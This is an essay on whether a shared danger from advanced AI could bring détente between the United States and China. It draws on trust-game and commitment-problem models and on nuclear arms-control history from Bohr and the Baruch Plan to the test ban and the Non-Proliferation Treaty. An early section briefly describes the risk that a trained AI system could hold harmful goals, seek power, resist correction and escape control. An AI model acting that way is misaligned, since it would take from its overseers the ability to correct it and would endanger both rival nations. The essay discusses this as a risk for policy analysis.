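# Could AI bring détente between the great powers, and what naivety would undermine it

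## What détente is, and when a shared danger makes it possible

Détente is a deliberate easing of tension between rivals who remain rivals. Diplomats have used the word, French for relaxation, since around 1912, when France and Germany tried and failed to calm their relations. It now usually refers to the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while competing for influence almost everywhere. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the idea. If the technology could ruin its makers as well as their enemies, the United States and China might have reason to hold back together, even though neither trusts the other. But they might not manage it, and a government that held back alone could suffer badly.

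Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state most closely associated with the détente of the 1970s, subtitled his Senate statement of 19 September 1974 "The Reality of Competition and the Imperative of Cooperation" (*Department of State Bulletin*, 1974). The news agency JTA reported in *Kissinger Says Settlement on Soviet Emigration Issue Is Within Sight* that he put special stress on eliminating the possibility of nuclear war. At the same hearing he answered senators' questions about Soviet emigration, a quarrel that détente had not ended. Two months earlier, the American diplomat Arthur Hartman had called détente a "process" and not an "alliance" in the title of a paper for a conference on the subject in England. The title appears in the Ditchley Foundation's *Issues for Detente in the Short Term* (1974).

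A practical test of Hartman's distinction is whether each state welcomes the other's growing power. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a state will welcome an increase in the power of another it sees as an ally, as Britain and France welcomed each other's arms after Hitler's rise. Under détente, each side still minds the other's new weapons and goes on building its own.

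Arms control is narrower than détente. It is an agreement to limit particular weapons, and it usually needs verification, meaning inspections or technical checks that a rival is keeping its word. Bitter enemies can sign such an agreement and remain just as hostile. Détente can make some progress without arms control, through confidence-building measures such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting arsenals. Peace, meaning only the absence of war, can hold between states that barely talk to each other. Détente makes that kind of peace less likely to break down by accident, but it leaves most of the rivals' disagreements unresolved.

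### Why AI could push rivals apart or together

Developers train today's AI systems on huge amounts of data, using huge amounts of compute (chips and computing time). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses "artificial general intelligence" for a system that would do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and "superintelligence" for one that would far outstrip them. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put an even chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved much closer, and a few people think we have already crossed the threshold. AI systems also help build their successors, so each generation could speed up the development of the next.

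AI could create enormous wealth. Rendall and colleagues cite Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if development continues without an agreement to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. Such growth might ease rivalry because there would be more to go round. It might equally intensify rivalry, since the gains would probably not reach every country at once, and uneven growth is one of the oldest explanations of war.

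Strategists worry most about AI as a weapon when it threatens nuclear deterrence. A sufficiently capable system might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through, and a country with such a system would no longer fear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts this. As Rendall and colleagues report his argument, countermeasures could defeat such schemes in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But even if he is right, leaders who suspected that their deterrent was failing might be quick to launch in a crisis.

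The danger to the makers comes from the way training works. Developers reward a system for its behaviour and mostly cannot see the reasons for it, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. A very capable system could turn out to have goals that harm people as a side effect, and it might resist correction. In the 2023 survey, forty percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. If such a system escaped control, it would be a shared danger, meaning it would harm both rivals whichever of them built it. That gives both a reason to slow down, even though the prospect of a decisive weapon gives each a reason to get there first.

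### The security dilemma and two opposite mistakes

No world government can enforce promises between states, so each has to look after its own safety, often in ways that make others less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. He contrasts it with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without endangering their neighbours. A navy that protects one country can threaten another. Before the First World War the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could threaten Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did aim its navy at Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own fleet put German colonies and trade at risk in any quarrel.

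A government that doesn't see the security dilemma tends to believe its good intentions are obvious, and so takes a rival's complaint as an admission of guilt. Jervis's example is the 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the Bible's line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. Senator Tom Connally then compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On that reasoning, no Soviet objection could have been sincere. The result is needless hostility, in which a government treats a rival who would have cooperated as one who never would. Jervis partly credits the détente of his own day to the correction of this mistake. By then most American decision-makers realised that the Soviet Union might really fear an American attack, and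 even among military officers 36 percent judged Soviet motives mainly defensive.

The opposite mistake is naivety, which means relying on an untested favourable assumption about a rival when being wrong would do serious harm. The standard example is the British in the 1930s. Partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, they were disposed to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy was well designed to avoid a needless quarrel with a Germany that wanted only fair treatment, but it "helped destroy Europe". Understanding the security dilemma makes this error more likely, because a leader who has learned that frightened states can look aggressive will be slower to recognise an aggressor. Jervis doesn't offer a rule for how much safety a state should demand. He thinks the French of the 1920s may have erred the other way, by demanding so much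 security that they increased the hostility they feared.

### A trust game in numbers

Jervis illustrates the problem with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag, the meal they all prefer, if everyone stays at his post. If one man runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts his companions may go for the rabbit first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust game. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other does too, but fears being cheated.

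Leaders can overlook the possibility of cooperation. In 1903 a British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan compared the effects of Britain, Russia or both building a line, and favoured building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building. The table below includes mutual restraint as an outcome when two powers each choose between racing ahead with a dangerous technology and holding back. The illustrative numbers show how much one of them values each outcome.

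| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This side races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be one side's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint. On average, restraint is worth 4p to that side, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. So two governments that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome will still race if each is only 60 percent sure that the other will show restraint.

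Naivety, or restraint against a rival who races, gives this side 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. Needless hostility, or racing against a rival who restrains, gives it 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. The threshold is the loss from naivety divided by the sum of the two losses, which is 2/3.

Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for the cheated side to recover some lost ground and end with 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), racing is still worth 2 + p, and the threshold drops to 1/3. Inspection helps even if the rival is no more trustworthy than before, because misplaced trust does less damage. This is the use Jervis sees in inspection, which relieves immediate worries and warns of later ones. Splitting one big bargain into many small ones has a similar effect, since each step shows whether the other side is cooperating and little is lost if it isn't.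 A less obvious option is to make the rival safer, because the rival has a threshold of its own. For this reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack.

All of this depends on racing alone being worth less than mutual restraint. If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth only 4p, which is less for any p up to 1. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end with 2 when they could have had 4. Raising the cheated side's payoff to 1.5 no longer makes restraint the better choice. Inspection could still make cooperation possible, but only by removing the gain from racing alone, for instance if discovery brought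 a response so fast that neither side could race alone for long.

Jervis notes that when players expect to meet again indefinitely, a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt, because cheating now loses them cooperation later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes an exception, in which each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition can't make them cooperate, because the loser of one round may not be alive for the next. If superintelligence would give one country permanent dominance, the great powers' rivalry is closer to the gunslingers' standoff than to a repeated game.

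Much of the argument over AI is therefore about whether winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that winning alone is worth much less than it looks, which would make the race a trust game. On its account, anyone who thinks superintelligence would confer decisive military power must also accept that rivals might fight to prevent it and that losing control of it would be ruinous. That inference is plausible, but leaders would have to believe in both the power and the dangers.

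### Which game the rival is playing

Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would stay stuck in a pure stag hunt, because if both prefer to cooperate and both know it, they can talk and agree to do so. But neither knows the other's preference. A government may be sure that its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt and have no idea whether its rival's are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Talk won't reveal the difference, because a state that planned to cheat would say the same things.

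This explains the interest in costly signals, which are acts that a state with bad intentions would not find worthwhile. Such an act therefore gives a rival evidence about the state's intentions. The numbers above show why expense alone isn't enough. Suppose a gesture would persuade the rival to switch from racing to restraint. An honest state then gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2, while a state that means to cheat gets 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3. If the gesture lowered either state's payoff by 2.5, only the cheat would find it worth making. The gesture has to hurt a cheat more than an honest state, as it would if a government scrapped equipment useful mainly for racing while its rival held back, or let in inspectors who would spot a sudden sprint.

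Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that trustworthy states can reassure each other, even when mistrust is deep, if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. This answers offensive realists, who hold that a prudent state must always assume the worst. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tests Kydd's model in the laboratory. It reports strong support for the direction of the predicted effects, with a reservation about how often cooperation followed. Players in a laboratory also have far less to lose than governments do, so this is modest evidence about how governments behave.

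In his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, however, Kydd rejects the common view that Washington and Moscow were both ready to compromise at the start of the Cold War and failed through misunderstanding. He argues that most of the mistrust was justified because the Soviet leadership was not trustworthy. If he is right, a failed attempt at reassurance may still have worked well as a test of whether the other side could be trusted.

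### Promises and shifting power

Rivals can be sincere and still fail to reach an agreement. Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should nearly always be some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting, and he gives two reasons they may not reach it. One is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, which they have reason to misrepresent. The other is the commitment problem, the difficulty of believing a promise that the other side may later have reason and power to break. This problem can prevent a bargain even when both sides understand each other's motives perfectly.

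A small example in the style of his model shows how. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. One state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now, but its rival is growing, and from next year that chance falls to 30 percent. Each side loses 2 by fighting. War now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, the rival can concede at most everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the rival need only offer enough to keep the declining state from fighting, which is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, or 0.9 in today's terms. Peace is worth at most 1.9 in total, so the declining state attacks.

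Both states would do better with a permanent 60–40 split, which would give the declining state 6 instead of 5 and the rising state 4 instead of the 1 it can expect from war. But nobody can hold the rising state to that split once it is strong. In Fearon's account, the declining state goes to war to escape the terms a stronger rival could later impose without fighting, even if it expects no invasion. He suggests that the rising state could limit or hand over some of the sources of its new strength, which it may have good reason to do if that averts an attack.

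AI could make such shifts in power faster and steeper than anything in Fearon's examples. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence. A promise to share the benefits later, or to use them kindly, is therefore a weak basis for détente. An arrangement that stops either side from pulling far ahead requires much less trust.

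### What a shared danger changes

Go back to the prisoner's dilemma, with 5 for racing alone, and add a danger that costs everyone D whenever anyone races. D stands for the size of the harm multiplied by its likelihood. Mutual restraint is still worth 4. Restraining while the rival races is now worth −D, racing alone is worth 5 − D, and a mutual race is worth 2 − D. Restraint pays if

4p − D(1 − p) ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p) − D,

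which reduces to p ≥ 2/(1 + D). If D is below 1, restraint never pays. If D is 3, an even chance that the rival will restrain is enough, and if D is 9, one chance in five will do. A large enough shared danger turns a prisoner's dilemma back into a trust game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a result of the same kind: cooperation becomes stable once the cost of losing control exceeds the advantage of being first.

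The term −D appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving only D multiplied by p, so the danger counts only to the extent that the rival is likely to restrain. If p is zero, restraint is worth −D and racing is worth 2 − D, so racing wins by 2 however large D is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on this cancellation. He studies a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, and finds that a bigger catastrophe doesn't deter either side. It only widens the range of conditions under which rational players continue despite a negative expected value. He contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before the race begins. The two results are compatible and differ mainly in what they assume about p. Once a government expects its rival to race, a greater danger won't make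 restraint more attractive, which is a reason to seek an understanding before that happens.

The danger may also come mostly from both powers racing at once. Suppose the risk subtracts only 0.5 from each side's payoff when one power races at leisure, but 3 when two race neck and neck. Racing alone is then worth 4.5, restraint against a racer −0.5, and a mutual race −1. Each side would most like to race alone, but if it is certain that the other will race, it does better to stop. In this game, which Jervis describes as Chicken, the side that seems to fear disaster less can use the shared danger to force the other to back down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which the leading country is frightened enough to pause while the one behind sees a chance to overtake and races on. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model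 of rival companies, includes a similar pattern in which the leader pauses and the follower always races. Fear of disaster may restrain the leader first, which does little for détente if the other side won't stop.

Leaders act on the danger they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues stress, and the two governments may not perceive the same one. Suppose one side puts D at 3 and the other at 0.5. For the second, racing alone is worth 4.5, more than mutual restraint, so it will race whatever the first does. If the first restrains because it assumes everybody can see the danger, it ends with −3 when it could have had −1 by racing too. Concerned people are especially prone to this form of naivety because the danger seems so plain to them. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

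It is just as possible that a rival fears the technology as much as anyone and races only because it doubts that its opponent does. Speeches about shared danger won't settle which case it is. Jervis observes that a state seeking cooperation has every reason to exaggerate how much it would lose from a breakdown, which gives its rival good reason to discount what it says. Precautions are better evidence. A government that truly fears losing control of its own AI will want to guard against that whatever its rival does, and will slow its own companies or pay for safety work at home. One that only wants the other side to slow down has little reason to do either.

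## 1945 to 1968: the atomic bomb, the Baruch Plan, the hotline and the test ban

In 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade the American and British leaders that the bomb could bring the great powers together. He had escaped from occupied Denmark the previous autumn and learned in England how far the Allies' secret bomb project had advanced. He didn't expect the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to survive the peace, and he thought an arms race would follow unless the Allies raised the subject with Moscow early.

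### Bohr's argument for openness

Bohr explained his reasoning in a memorandum to President Franklin Roosevelt in July 1944. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reprints long passages of it. He argued that the United States would eventually lose any lead it had, and that the danger would be permanent. Ordinary agreements couldn't remove the danger, because a country might prepare a bomb in secret, so governments would have to open their industry and even their military preparations to one another. No government would normally accept that, but Bohr thought the bomb gave them a new reason to, since openness could now protect them from an unprecedented danger. He also expected that people who could see how other countries lived and worked would lose some of their distrust on other matters.

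Bohr wanted to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready, because a later offer would look like coercion. The first conversation could cover what each ally would do if the physics that scientists everywhere already knew led to such a weapon, without revealing how to build one. He thought governments could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would give up. In trust-game terms, he was proposing a low-risk way to learn the Soviet payoffs. He was less cautious in predicting what the Allies would learn. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he wrote that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once everyone had considered the consequences of refusing.

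Neither Winston Churchill nor Franklin Roosevelt took Bohr's advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, described the episode in a 1964 talk that Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Churchill's scientific adviser had not prepared him for Bohr's visit, and Bohr could hardly talk. Roosevelt was friendlier when they met in August 1944, and Bohr left greatly encouraged. But according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he had made little impression on Roosevelt except as a possible security risk. On 19 September the two leaders agreed on a note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), that rejected telling the world about the project, code-named "tube alloys", and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted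 a private word with Stalin, not a public announcement.

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Harry Truman left his interpreter behind, walked over to Stalin and privately but vaguely mentioned a powerful new weapon. Stalin wished him luck with it. He already knew about the project because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, had been passing information to Moscow. An earlier and franker approach would therefore have given little away, but it is unclear whether it would have achieved anything. Oppenheimer said that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope", though he thought the attempt might have cured Americans of their delusions about secrecy.

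### The Baruch Plan and who would go first

After Hiroshima, international control of atomic energy went from a physicist's idea to American policy within months. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. US Under-Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a panel led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority to work out what control would involve. Oppenheimer was its leading physicist. The panel published its answer in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

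The panel didn't believe that inspection alone could work. Many of the steps in making reactor fuel are also steps in making a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The panel proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards, and run every plant that could yield material for a bomb. Governments could still do research and run power stations under licence. Inspectors would no longer need to guess at intentions, because anyone else running a plant that could yield bomb material would already be breaking the rules. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would start a new arms race far ahead of the others.

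The panel wrongly thought the Authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. The larger difficulty was that the United States would hand over information first, then plants, and its bombs only at the end, and the panel set no date for the country to stop making more.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, so he changed it to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry and to make a survey of the world's uranium an early task. Above all, he wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, as he said in his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He also said in the speech that no great power should be able to use its veto in the United Nations Security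 Council to protect itself. He thought there would be no time for debate, because once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within a year.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later, proposing much the same steps in the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each would then pass its own laws to punish violators, and the Security Council would supervise the arrangement with the veto intact. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report of the time, Gromyko argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

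Each government had good reason to see the other's plan as a trap. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its progress early, and the United States could then withdraw, keeping both the information and its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviet Union also had some reason to fear that a map of its plants would be used to choose targets, since several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop it from getting the bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist for much of his life, wanted the United States to threaten war.

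Gromyko's plan looked just as bad to Washington. The United States would destroy the weapon with which it hoped to offset the Soviet army in Europe, in exchange for a promise that nobody could check. Each government was asking the other to restrain first and risk ending up with the 0 in the earlier table.

The veto was debated at length but was probably the least important issue. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the voting rules were. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

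By the summer of 1946 the Americans had lost what hope they had, and Zaidi and Dafoe think both governments kept talking mainly for propaganda. The clearest evidence on the Soviet side comes from Stalin's cables, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported from New York that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. This looked like a large concession, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and had no intention of stopping it. The commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept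 them from going further.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within about four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile, and believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. He was too optimistic about what a rival could do, which is as easy a mistake as being too optimistic about what a rival wants. His mistake also made delay seem less risky. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most American policymakers worried too little about an arms race because they were sure they would win it. The number of atomic weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

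### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe, whose interest in the case comes from AI, conclude that the Baruch Plan faced too many obstacles for better diplomacy alone to have saved it. The most stubborn obstacle, which they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. It is hard to think of any arrangement in 1946 that would have given the Americans enough information without looking to Stalin like a threat to his survival. He was also firmly opposed to foreign missions on Soviet soil and didn't seem much afraid of atomic war. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

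The French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised his country's delegation at the time, was more regretful. In the IAEA Bulletin (1986), he wrote that a Soviet proposal of 1947, which included international inspection, closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He argued that such a treaty, if universally accepted, could have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. The resemblance is real, but the main difficulty was that the Soviet position in 1947 still required the United States to give up its bombs while Stalin was secretly building his own. The 1968 treaty let the great powers keep theirs.

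Other historians blame both governments. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither was prepared to take the risks the other required. Gromyko also recalled that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons either, which fits this view. Even those who think there was a chance of agreement usually have to imagine a large change in the facts. Vladislav Zubok, for example, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

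The sceptics seem right about the outcome, at least while Stalin lived. But the negotiations were a poor test of Soviet intentions, because even a trustworthy government would have rejected Baruch's plan if it was frightened, just as a trustworthy American government would have rejected Gromyko's. Yet each side treated the other's refusal as evidence of bad faith. If the Allies had privately asked the Soviets Bohr's question in 1944, they would have learned more about those intentions at less risk.

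### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower made a smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. He recommended the idea partly because it could begin without a worldwide system of inspection. He also saw a competitive advantage, noting in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

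The Soviet Union was sceptical at first, with good reason. Molotov told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1954 that nuclear power stations produce material for bombs, so the scheme would spread that material around the world. Gerard Smith, who advised Dulles on atomic matters, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. Moscow joined anyway because it wanted influence and scientific contacts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. While the two powers negotiated its rules, the Soviet Union supported India and other developing countries that opposed strict safeguards.

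India shows what could go wrong. Canada supplied it with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor and trained Indian scientists. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. In 1974 it exploded a device made with the reactor's plutonium and called the test a peaceful explosion. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites Atoms for Peace as a warning against AI agreements, because the technology it shared and the people it trained sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. That is a fair description of India, but many other countries received reactors and training and never built a bomb. The agency that came out of the Atoms for Peace speech also later supplied the inspectors for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was naive to rely on a recipient's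 word, but that doesn't mean it was naive to cooperate with the Soviet Union.

### What changed after Cuba

By October 1962 Washington had plenty of reasons not to trust Moscow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped nuclear tests in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing, with a long series that included the largest nuclear explosion ever. It must have prepared for this while its diplomats were still negotiating a ban. Kennedy said the following March that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Then the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Gromyko, now foreign minister, assured Kennedy in person that Soviet help to the island was purely defensive, when Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles.

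The two weeks that followed brought both countries closer to nuclear war than either government wanted, and some of the worst moments came from people acting without direction from either leader. On 27 October a Soviet officer in Cuba ordered an American spy plane shot down without Moscow's approval. The same day another American plane strayed over Siberia, and American destroyers harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Communication was slow. A crucial letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took around twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance over the radio to save time. He withdrew the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

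The Cuban missile crisis made the shared danger vivid to Kennedy and Khrushchev, the two people who could act on it. Each also saw his rival accept an embarrassing compromise to avoid a war, which is much harder to fake than a speech about peace. In the terms of the previous section, the crisis raised both the perceived danger and the estimated chance of restraint.

The Cuban missile crisis pushed the two sides towards competition as well as cooperation. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and over the next decade the Soviet Union built enough missiles to prevent it. Talks on banning nuclear tests stalled the winter after the crisis. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three visits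 a year because he believed an American negotiator had hinted that three would be enough. Kennedy's government denied any such hint and wouldn't accept fewer than seven.

### Kennedy's speech, the hotline and the test ban

Kennedy broke the deadlock with a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He criticised Moscow's attitude but also asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union, and he spoke of the Soviet people's enormous losses in the Second World War. Few American presidents had talked about the Soviet Union in this way. He appealed to self-interest rather than trust, saying that even the most hostile nations would keep the treaty obligations that were in their own interest, and only those. He announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't.

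This resembled the uninspected moratorium he had sworn never to offer again, but the United States could detect violations without inspections. An open-air explosion scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the site, which is how the Americans had discovered the Soviet test of 1949. If the Soviet Union cheated, Washington would know soon afterwards and could resume its own tests.

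Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It was a teleprinter link through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and it carried text so that leaders had time to think and translators had time to be accurate. The hotline was purely a confidence-building measure, since it limited no weapons and revealed no secrets. It would help even two governments that completely distrusted each other, as long as neither wanted an accidental war. Its first serious use was in June 1967, when Israel was fighting its Arab neighbours and the American and Soviet fleets were uncomfortably close in the Mediterranean.

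The test ban followed quickly. American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text in Moscow on 25 July, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators avoided the argument over inspectors by leaving out underground tests, because each side could then check the other's compliance without entering its territory. There was also a domestic reason to act, because fallout from the tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth.

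Both governments also wanted a ban on open-air testing because it would make it harder for other countries to develop a bomb, and both were worried about China. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wouldn't discuss it, although Soviet talks with a Chinese delegation in Moscow were failing that same month. So the common interest in stopping a third country was strong enough to support a treaty but not a joint operation. China and France refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

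The 1963 test ban treaty was easy to agree on because it was modest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous underground testing programme and stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. Both powers conducted more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty ended most of the fallout and gave the two governments an agreement they could both be seen to keep, but it did very little to slow the arms race.

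In August 1962 the Soviet Union rejected a partial test ban, offered by the United States and Britain, that was much like the one it accepted eleven months later. The Cuban missile crisis came in between, but so did the open break with China and the end of a large round of Soviet testing, which left Moscow with less to lose by stopping. Cuba probably did most to make the leaders want an agreement more urgently, but it is less clear that it would have been enough without the other two changes.

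### Osgood's plan and Etzioni's test of it

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood had already proposed a way for two hostile powers to start easing their rivalry, which he called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. A government first announces publicly that it intends to reduce tension. It then makes a series of small concessions, announcing each in advance, carrying it out on schedule, and inviting the rival to respond without specifying how. It continues for a while even if the rival does nothing. Each concession must be easy for the rival to observe, and none may weaken the government's ability to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the government makes bigger concessions. If the rival tries to take advantage, the government resists firmly and then returns to the plan.

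The steps give each side evidence of whether its rival can be trusted. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be trustworthy or a cheat, and that a trustworthy rival would answer a gesture nine times in ten, but a cheat only three times in ten. One answered gesture raises the government's estimate that the rival is trustworthy from 50 percent to 75, above the two-thirds needed for restraint in the earlier trust game. A second raises it to 90. But a cheat can easily return small gestures, so steps that are safer for the side making them may reveal less about the rival. If a cheat would answer eight times in ten, hoping for something worth stealing later, it takes six answered gestures in a row to pass two-thirds.

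The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, that events in 1963 came close to a trial of this theory. Kennedy made his speech and stopped atmospheric tests. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts, and Khrushchev announced a halt to strategic bomber production. The two sides traded small concessions at the United Nations, then agreed to the hotline and the test ban. In the autumn Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon and approved American wheat sales to the Soviet Union, and both governments supported a resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The pace slowed by late October, and Kennedy's assassination in November ended the sequence.

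The timing fits Osgood's theory well, and Moscow's quick response is hard to reconcile with the idea that a hostile power will simply take a concession and give nothing back. But the episode has serious weaknesses as a test of the theory. Most of the gestures gave up little. The United States had finished a large series of tests in 1962 and had plenty of data to study, and the Soviet Union was already prioritizing missiles over bombers. The theory predicts that small steps will lead to larger ones, but the trial ended before either side took a step that would have harmed it if the other had cheated. A single case also can't separate the effect of the gestures from that of the missile crisis or the quarrel with China. Both countries kept building missiles throughout. The events of 1963 support the narrower claim that a public, checkable gesture can get talks moving between governments that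 already have other reasons to agree.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The same kind of common interest produced a much larger agreement in 1968, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear states, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep the bomb away from West Germany. For several years the main obstacle was an American plan for a nuclear fleet that NATO allies, including the West Germans, would help run. Once Washington dropped the plan, the two governments moved quickly and presented identical drafts in August 1967. They opened the treaty for signature on 1 July 1968.

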